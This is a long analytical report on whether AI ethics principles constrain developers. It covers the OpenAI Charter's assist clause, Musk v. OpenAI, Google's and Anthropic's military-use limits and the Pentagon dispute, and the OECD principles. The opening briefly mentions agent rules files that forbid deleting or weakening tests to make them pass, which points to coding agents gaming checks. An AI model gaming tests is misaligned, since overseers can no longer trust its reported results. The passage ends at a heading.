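As Gao and colleagues point out, a file that guides work inside a project will naturally mention the people in that project, which partly explains the absence of the public. Incentives probably matter too. A rule against deleting a colleague's work protects the team that writes it, whereas testing for discrimination takes time and mainly benefits people outside the team. Few of these rules appear to require anything burdensome that developers would not have done anyway, so they are weak evidence that principles constrain anyone.

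The files show that people can turn some broad principles into concrete instructions, which is close to what Hagendorff wanted. One file forbids an agent to "delete or weaken tests just to make them pass", which is far easier to check than a commitment to reliability. But Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey the instructions. Developers can enforce some rules with settings or scripts that block a forbidden command, but only 1.4% of the files with ethics-related content were of this technical kind. The sample also excludes private projects, so it does not show what instructions frontier companies give their own agents.

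### The comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt explains the weakness of AI principles by comparing them with the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. The two sets are similar, which encouraged hopes that principles would work as well in AI as in medicine. Mittelstadt argues that principles work in medicine because of duties, methods and sanctions that AI development lacks.

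Doctors have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first. Employees of an AI company owe such duties mainly to its shareholders. Hospitals also face commercial pressure, but strict rules protect patients from it.

Medicine has also had centuries to turn broad commitments into detailed practice. Doctors seldom reason from principles alone, because hospital policies, ethics committees and earlier cases help them decide what respect for autonomy requires. AI developers have no comparable body of cases to help them apply a guideline on fairness. People can sincerely disagree about what fairness means, so by all signing the same document they may only postpone the argument until someone has to build something.

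A negligent doctor can be sued and lose their licence, whereas the ACM can at most expel a member. Mittelstadt concludes that developers give up nothing by signing a code without clear and enforceable obligations, while signing can immediately improve their reputation.

The comparison does not show which of these differences matters most. The medical software developer whom Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed did not belong to a licensed profession, yet the company followed strict requirements because the law regulated its product. Legal duties attached to a product may therefore constrain developers in some of the ways a professional licence does. If so, AI principles could have an effect without AI becoming a profession like medicine.

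Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, more harshly calls the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Defenders reply that such criticism expects a principle to do the job of a rule. "Do no harm" gives the people who write detailed rules a starting point and shapes what doctors regard as acceptable, even though it does not tell a surgeon how to operate. Doctors once widely assumed that they knew best, for example, but informed consent is now standard. A doctor who believes in patients' autonomy will make sure that they understand their options instead of settling for a signature. On this view, principles make binding rules work better but should not be expected to replace them.

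That is a good answer to the claim that principles are useless, but a weaker one to Mittelstadt, who agrees that principles gave medicine a common moral language and would even count AI principles as a success if they led to a regulatory framework with clear duties to users. In medicine, it is also hard to separate the effect of the principles on doctors from the effect of legal requirements introduced around the same time. The United States, for example, passed the National Research Act in 1974 after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The ACM experiments don't resolve the matter either, because a professional culture takes years to change and the researchers measured only people's immediate answers.

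Mittelstadt proposes licensing developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with public-sector systems such as police facial recognition. Earlier proposals to license computing professionals have had little success, and licensed engineers would still work for companies that set their priorities. Mittelstadt therefore also wants AI ethics to address organisations and their business models, since codes for individuals draw attention to employees' misconduct and away from the company's decisions. This applies especially to frontier AI, where engineers may run the safety tests but executives decide whether to release the model.

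## The OpenAI Charter of 2018

The OpenAI Charter is a one-page statement of how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, intends to act as it builds more capable AI. OpenAI published it in April 2018, when it was a non-profit laboratory a little over two years old. Unlike the ACM code, which addresses individual programmers, the Charter covers decisions that only executives and directors can make. It also includes an unusually demanding promise that OpenAI would, under certain conditions, stop competing with a rival and help it instead.

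### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would consider the mission fulfilled even if its work only helped others build such systems. The Charter groups its promises under four headings.

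Under the first heading, broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It adds that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A person owed such a duty, such as a doctor's patient, can usually sue over a breach, but humanity cannot sue OpenAI, so the legal term adds little here.

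On long-term safety, OpenAI promises to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage other developers to adopt that research. Its promise to help a rival also comes under this heading. On technical leadership, it argues that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. On cooperation, it promises to work with other institutions and to provide public goods, which in 2018 included publishing most of its research. It warned that safety and security concerns would later lead it to publish less.

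These promises leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. A company that has to stay at the cutting edge has a reason to race, even if it worries about races. Because OpenAI predicted that it would publish less, an outsider can't easily tell whether a withheld paper breaks the promise of cooperation or is part of the predicted reduction. OpenAI also said that it expected to need "substantial resources", without setting limits on how it would raise them. Most of the Charter therefore states principles, and the promise to help a rival comes closest to a checkable commitment.

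### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

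The reasoning behind the assist clause is sound but limited. A leading developer may cut its safety tests short because it fears that the runner-up will overtake it, and it can slow down if the runner-up withdraws. But the clause binds only OpenAI, and only when OpenAI is behind. In a close race, each developer can believe that it is ahead, so the clause is least likely to apply when the pressure to skimp on safety is greatest.

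Two forecasts from late 2026 show how hard the trigger would be to apply. On 25 November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The start of 2028 was 13 months away, well within the Charter's two years. In October the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. His forecast is more ambiguous because it gave no probability and only the early end of its range meets the trigger.

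Neither Legg nor Hassabis was forecasting AGI as the Charter defines it. Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Such a system might still not outperform humans at most economically valuable work, especially if that includes nursing and plumbing, which the Charter leaves unclear. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether one trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity. Most paid work doesn't require that kind of ability, so the Charter's AGI could arrive before Hassabis's.

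A forecast for the whole field also differs from a forecast for one project. Suppose there is a 65% chance that somebody builds AGI within the two years. One developer would need more than three quarters of that chance (0.50 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.77) to have a better-than-even chance of getting there first. No developer would have that much if three or four were close together. However, "success" need not mean coming first. If the leaders are months apart, several of them, including OpenAI, could each have a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. The Charter has no rule for choosing between two such rivals.

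OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious" either, and presumably it would decide for itself whether a competitor qualified. In a 2015 email that later became public through litigation, Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk that someone other than Google should develop such AI first, so it would have been awkward for OpenAI to conclude a few years later that Google's project deserved its help. The Charter also leaves open whose estimate of the odds counts, whether assistance means staff, computing power or the models themselves, and whether OpenAI would have to withdraw products that already earn money. US antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals not to compete, so OpenAI could leave the market on its own, but a negotiated exit would invite scrutiny.

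Anyone who accepts Legg's number could argue that it is time to discuss the clause, but could not show that OpenAI has broken it. OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause as part of a structure that "aligns our incentives with a good outcome". Neither that essay nor the principles Altman published in 2026 states that the trigger has been met or names a project that might meet it.

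OpenAI briefly considered joining a rival in November 2023, after its board removed Altman as chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then on the board, later testified that Anthropic had proposed a merger in which it would take over OpenAI's leadership. The merger did not go ahead because of practical obstacles. The episode did not really test the clause, because the proposal arose from a leadership crisis rather than a finding that Anthropic was close to AGI.

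### Whether the Charter still applies

OpenAI has not formally replaced the Charter. Its website still carried the text in June 2026, including the assist clause and the example trigger. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), dated 26 April, lists five principles that "guide our work": democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It mentions neither the Charter nor the promise to stop competing.

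The newer list omits the assist clause, but Altman did not repeal the Charter. Euronews (2026) therefore went further than the evidence when it concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. The omission still weakens the promise in practice, because a manager can now point to the newer list if an employee quotes the clause in an argument about strategy.

The nearest equivalent in the new list is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the assist clause in one respect, since it could apply while OpenAI is in the lead. But it is a prediction, with no triggering condition and no promise to stop competing. Altman also promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but did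 not explain why the assist clause was missing.

A letter Altman sent to staff in May 2025 suggests a possible reason. He wrote that OpenAI's cap on investors' returns had made sense when one dominant AGI effort seemed likely, but no longer did with many AGI companies. The assist clause also makes most sense when one project is clearly ahead. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI had presented both the cap and the clause as safeguards on its incentives. It abolished the cap in a restructuring in October 2025.

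The wording of OpenAI's mission has attracted more attention than the clause. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company had dropped the word "safely". In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the statements in the non-profit's tax filings and found that the word disappeared in the 2024 version, which kept only the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The deletion is weaker evidence of a retreat than it seems, because the Charter's own mission sentence never included "safely". In 2018 OpenAI put its safety promises in the clauses that followed, so what has happened to those clauses matters more.

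OpenAI says it has kept to its mission. Altman defends its vast purchases of computing power as a way to put AI in everyone's hands. On safety, he emphasises iterative deployment, releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each. He says OpenAI learned this strategy from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it hesitated to release because of a worry he now calls "misplaced". The Charter's terms are too permissive to disprove any of this, since they call for both technical leadership and substantial resources. OpenAI has also accepted some delay for safety, as when it shelved a model in September 2026, but it has not yet had to give up its position for a rival.

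### How a founding text acquires legal force

OpenAI's governing legal document was not the Charter but the certificate of incorporation that its founders filed in Delaware in 2015, which dedicated the non-profit's assets to a charitable purpose. Directors of a charity must use its assets for its purpose, and a state attorney general can take them to court if they don't. Donors usually can't, unless they attached conditions to their gifts or have some other special interest. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because it was incorporated there, and California's because it operated there.

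The Charter gained some legal force through contracts. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise far more money than it expected to get from donors. It said that investors and employees had to sign agreements putting its obligation to the Charter ahead of their financial returns. These agreements helped protect directors from investors who might object to an expensive safety decision, but they didn't give the public a right to demand such a decision.

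In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, on the ground that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Almost all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Employees can hold executives to a company's promises, but here they sided with the chief executive against the board responsible for the mission. Because the board did not allege a breach of the Charter, the episode is better evidence of how weak the board's legal authority was in practice than of the Charter's own effect.

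The attorneys general had more success. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. It reversed this part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general and civic leaders. When the restructuring closed in October, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and about a quarter of the shares. According to *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*, the foundation can block major business decisions and fire executives.

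Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out the conditions for OpenAI's restructuring in a statement of no objection. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law, which only requires directors to balance the two and lets only shareholders above a minimum holding sue if they don't. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, secured commitments in a separate agreement.

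This is better evidence of constraint than anything in the history of the assist clause, because OpenAI gave up a structure it had publicly said it wanted. The officials could go to court over the non-profit's charitable purpose, which made that purpose harder to ignore. Musk added to the pressure by suing to stop the conversion. The foundation's independence was limited at first, because all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. Jennings required at least one more director from outside the company's board within a year. None of this establishes when OpenAI should step aside for a rival, although a foundation that controls the company could order it to.

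### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in February 2018, shortly before it published the Charter. His lawsuit therefore depended less on the Charter than on what Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, had allegedly promised about OpenAI's non-profit purpose. Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case and filed a new one in federal court that August.

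Musk's case against OpenAI narrowed before it reached a jury. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers threw out the breach of contract claims, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. In August 2025 she permanently dismissed two civil racketeering claims and allowed OpenAI to countersue over what it called a "sham bid" by Musk to buy its assets, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). Musk dropped the fraud claims days before the trial opened in late April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left breach of charitable trust, the claim that the defendants had misused assets given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, the claim that they had kept benefits they should not have.

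Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman and Brockman had turned the donations into an $800 billion business that abandoned its mission. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Molo compared this to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. Molo also questioned Brockman about writing in an early journal entry that excluding Musk and setting up a for-profit company would be "morally bankrupt". The entry suggests that Brockman saw a moral problem at the time, but it does not establish that the donations carried a legal condition.

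OpenAI argued that Musk's donations came without conditions, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and tried to merge it into his car company, Tesla. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor, xAI. If true, this damages Musk's credibility as a defender of OpenAI's mission, but a self-interested donor can still be right that a charity misused its assets.

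On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to choose between these accounts. The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its profit caps. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the breach.

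OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the result "a substantive one", while Musk called it a "calendar technicality". Savitt is partly right, because the jurors had to decide what Musk knew and when, and they rejected his timeline. But they did not decide whether the donations had created a charitable trust, whether the for-profit business had breached it or whether anyone had profited unjustly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk's own conduct should bar the claims. The case therefore does not vindicate OpenAI's conduct or establish that founders may abandon their promises. Before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers had refused to dismiss the charitable trust claim or decide it without a jury, so a donor's claim of this kind can get to trial, although her decision was far from a ruling that the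 donor should win.

Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026) reported on 26 May, in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, that his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the trial on separate antitrust claims. An appeal on the charitable trust claim would be difficult because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

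The time limit for suing is a particular problem for anyone who wants to enforce a founding promise. OpenAI changed in stages, adding a for-profit arm in 2019, taking a $10 billion investment from Microsoft in 2023 and restructuring in 2025. A donor who sues at the first stage may be unable to show much harm, but waiting until the harm is clear may mean missing the deadline. Attorneys general are better placed, since California law gives the state's attorney general ten years to bring a case over charitable assets. They also answer to voters and can negotiate instead of suing, as they did with OpenAI in 2025.

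## Google's and Anthropic's limits on military use

Google and Anthropic have each had a military customer whose demands conflicted with the company's written limits. Google published its limits in 2018 after employees protested, and dropped them in 2025. Anthropic refused to give up two limits on how the US military could use its model Claude, and in early 2026 the government tried to bar it from federal business.

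### Project Maven and the pledge of 2018

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage, because it had far more video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied software that helped identify vehicles and other objects. Most Google employees learned of the work only when Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. About 4,000 signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

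Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review. The contract was small, but internal emails obtained by The Intercept mentioned a budget of $250 million a year as the programme grew. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the next year.

Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles. They set out seven aims and ruled out four kinds of application: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. These limits were narrower than the staff had asked for, and Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The weapons clause covered technology whose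 main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", so Google could have argued that it did not cover software for labelling drone video.

Google had already decided to leave Maven when it published the principles, so its staff deserve the credit for that decision. The first big test of the principles came in October 2018, when Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit the principles, but also that it lacked some of the required government certifications. The missing certifications make the appeal to principle less impressive, because Google was unlikely to win and so gave up little by withdrawing.

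### How Google applied the principles

Google set up a team to make initial assessments of new products and deals, with senior experts to advise it and a council of executives for the hardest cases. In December 2018 it said it had completed more than 100 reviews and would hold back a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions. Amazon and Microsoft were selling such services at the time, so Google gave up business that its rivals were taking. Google later released a tool that recognises celebrities, but only to approved media customers, and let the celebrities opt out.

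Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud unit had turned down a financial firm that wanted to use AI in lending decisions, because reviewers feared it would reproduce racial and gender bias. Google also blocked new features for analysing people's emotions. These cases suggest that Google's review could stop a product. They are hard to generalise from, since the accounts come largely from Google and its executives, and the company never published a full list of what it had approved. Fear of bad publicity or of regulators might also have stopped some of these products even if Google had had no AI principles.

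None of the cases involved weapons, and Google went back to military customers while the pledge was still in force. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. A rule about a technology's main purpose is hard to apply to general computing services, because the customer decides what to run on them. When employees held sit-ins over the Israeli contract in April 2024, Google fired about 50 people, saying they had disrupted its offices.

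### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing for leadership in it, and that democracies should lead. They concluded that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Hassabis had earlier signed the Asilomar principles, which call for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

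This argument gives reasonable grounds for redrawing Google's limits on weapons work, but not for removing them, as Google did. Someone who thinks democracies need strong defences can reasonably object to a flat ban, and a general model is harder to classify by its main purpose than a program that labels drone images. The argument is even weaker as an explanation for why Google dropped the surveillance pledge, which ruled out only surveillance that broke accepted norms. The new text promises human oversight and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but does not name anything that Google will refuse to build.

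In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. In December Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. By June 2026 the Pentagon was testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Google's return to defence work was well under way by 2022, before the revision, but the revision removed a text that employees or journalists could have quoted against the newer deals.

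### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, as Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California recounts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser terms than the commercial one. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits are separate from Anthropic's scaling policy, which deals with dangerous model capabilities.

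The Department accepted the limits for a long time and, while they were in place, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. But in autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

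Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans. Amodei acknowledged that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

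The Department's main argument was about who should decide the limits on military use. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the later appeal. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said it cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. But a supplier that states its terms in advance and offers to leave has no veto over a customer that can buy elsewhere.

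The practical objection is harder to dismiss because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to return a call. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

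On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

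### The government's measures and the courts

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

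Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers told it they had doubts about staying. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had since risen. Lin replied that the rise reflected the preliminary injunction she had granted in March, which suspended the measures being challenged in her court.

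The two designations led to separate cases. Lin decided the first on 27 August 2026. It concerned a law aimed at the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public statements. Michael's memo justifying the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also rejected Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but noted that the Department remained free to choose another supplier.

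The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under this law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed the "financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

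In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He wrote that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority answered that the Department would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training.

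This reasoning seems to cover any developer that trains its models to refuse some requests, as all the leading ones do. In the case before Lin, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

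The statutory rulings are compatible, since the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about motive: Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the appeals court concluded that the Department had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. The appeals court's account explains why the Department would stop buying Claude better than it explains why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying it for civilian work.

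In practice the Pentagon's exclusion remains in force. It covers the Department's own systems and the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with contractors and agencies. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Department was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Other parts of the government have been less consistent. The National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, but by June parts of the agency had lost access to a newer version, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

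On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

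### Claude inside Palantir's Maven

After Google left Project Maven, Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work and built the Maven system that the US military now uses to find and select targets. Anthropic supplied Claude to the military partly through contractors like Palantir, so its limits depended on those companies and their users following them.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Maven, which reportedly ran Claude at the time, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released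 its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

In June Amodei said that a human makes the final decision on a strike, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in Minab (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). This is consistent with Anthropic's evidence to Lin that once Claude runs on military systems, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov keeps risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read them. The Northern District of California therefore described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means. The evidence helped Anthropic show that it could not sabotage a military operation, but it also means that Anthropic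 could not detect a breach of its own limits.

Even with full access to the records, Anthropic might have found no breach in the Minab strike. If an officer approved the target, the strike was not autonomous warfare in the ordinary sense, however heavily the officer relied on the software. An officer who has to approve hundreds of targets a day may have little time to question any of them, but a limit on full autonomy does not require a minimum level of human attention. Anthropic's wording excludes weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, but not most of what Maven reportedly does.

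Anthropic could still ask its contractors what they were doing, but even that proved risky. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection. Michael nevertheless cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic, and the appeals court relied on the dispute when it upheld the designation. This gives suppliers a reason to avoid asking whether customers are respecting their terms.

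### Why Anthropic held out and Google did not

Staff pressure led Google to make its pledge but did not keep it in place. The employees who protested in 2018 had no formal say over the text, and by 2024 Google was willing to fire protesters. Anthropic's chief executive defended the company's limits himself, so employees did not have to pressure him to do so. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the Pentagon still tested their employers' models as replacements.

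Where each company wrote its limits also mattered. Google interpreted its own principles and could delete them without asking a customer. Anthropic could also rewrite its usage policy, and it did remove most of the restrictions, but military contractors had accepted the remaining two as terms of supply. The Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to remove them, which forced the company to give an explicit answer. These two limits also named particular uses, so they clearly conflicted with "all lawful uses".

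Google gave up little at first. The Maven contract was tiny for a company whose parent had revenue of $111 billion in 2017, and keeping it might have driven away engineers Google wanted. By 2025 military demand for AI was much larger, so staying out meant giving up more. Anthropic had far more to lose, with billions of dollars at stake as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and still held to its limits. That is stronger evidence of constraint than anything in the history of the Asilomar principles or the OpenAI Charter. It is less clear how much the written terms contributed, because Amodei evidently believed in the limits and might have held to them even if they had not been written down. Once he had defended them in public, giving way would also have damaged his credibility with staff and customers.

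Neither company's refusal stopped the military from finding another supplier. Palantir took up Maven after Google left, and Google is now among the candidates to replace Anthropic. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever gets that work will have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

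## The OECD AI Principles of 2019

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019. They were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Dozens of governments have accepted them, which makes them harder to change than the limits that Google and Anthropic set for themselves and could each rewrite. But no company has promised the OECD that it will follow the principles.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) commits the states that accept it, called adherents, to promote and implement five principles for trustworthy AI and to follow five further recommendations in their national policies. This commitment is political, unlike an OECD decision, which is legally binding on members. The OECD expects adherents to "do their best" to implement the recommendation, but they face no penalty if they don't.

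The text also "calls on" companies and everyone else who builds or operates AI to apply the five principles. But only states can adhere, so critics and employees have no company signature to cite. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, accordingly classes the text as applying mainly to government in its entry *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)*.

### Drafting and adoption

In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to set up an expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD lists 55 members of the group, 33 of them on delegations from governments or the European Commission. Four people represented business, including staff of Microsoft and IBM, and two represented trade unions. The invited experts included Verity Harding of DeepMind, Jack Clark of OpenAI, who later co-founded Anthropic, and academics from Harvard and MIT. Russia, Singapore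 and the United Arab Emirates took part although they were not OECD members, but China did not take part.

Developers had a smaller share of the seats than at Asilomar, and government officials made the final decisions. The committee turned the group's work into a draft, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. The OECD normally acts only when all its members agree, so governments with very different views on regulation had to accept every line. This favours general wording, much as the 90% threshold did at Asilomar.

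The first 42 adherents were the OECD's 36 members at the time and six other countries, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). A month later, leaders of the G20 group of large economies, meeting in Osaka, welcomed G20 AI principles drawn from the OECD's. This extended the wording to China, India and Russia, which had not adhered to the OECD recommendation.

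The OECD's overview of the principles gives the number of adherents as 47, which seems out of date. According to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), Saudi Arabia was one of ten non-members that had adhered by June 2025. With the OECD's 38 members, that makes at least 48 adherents.

### What the principles ask

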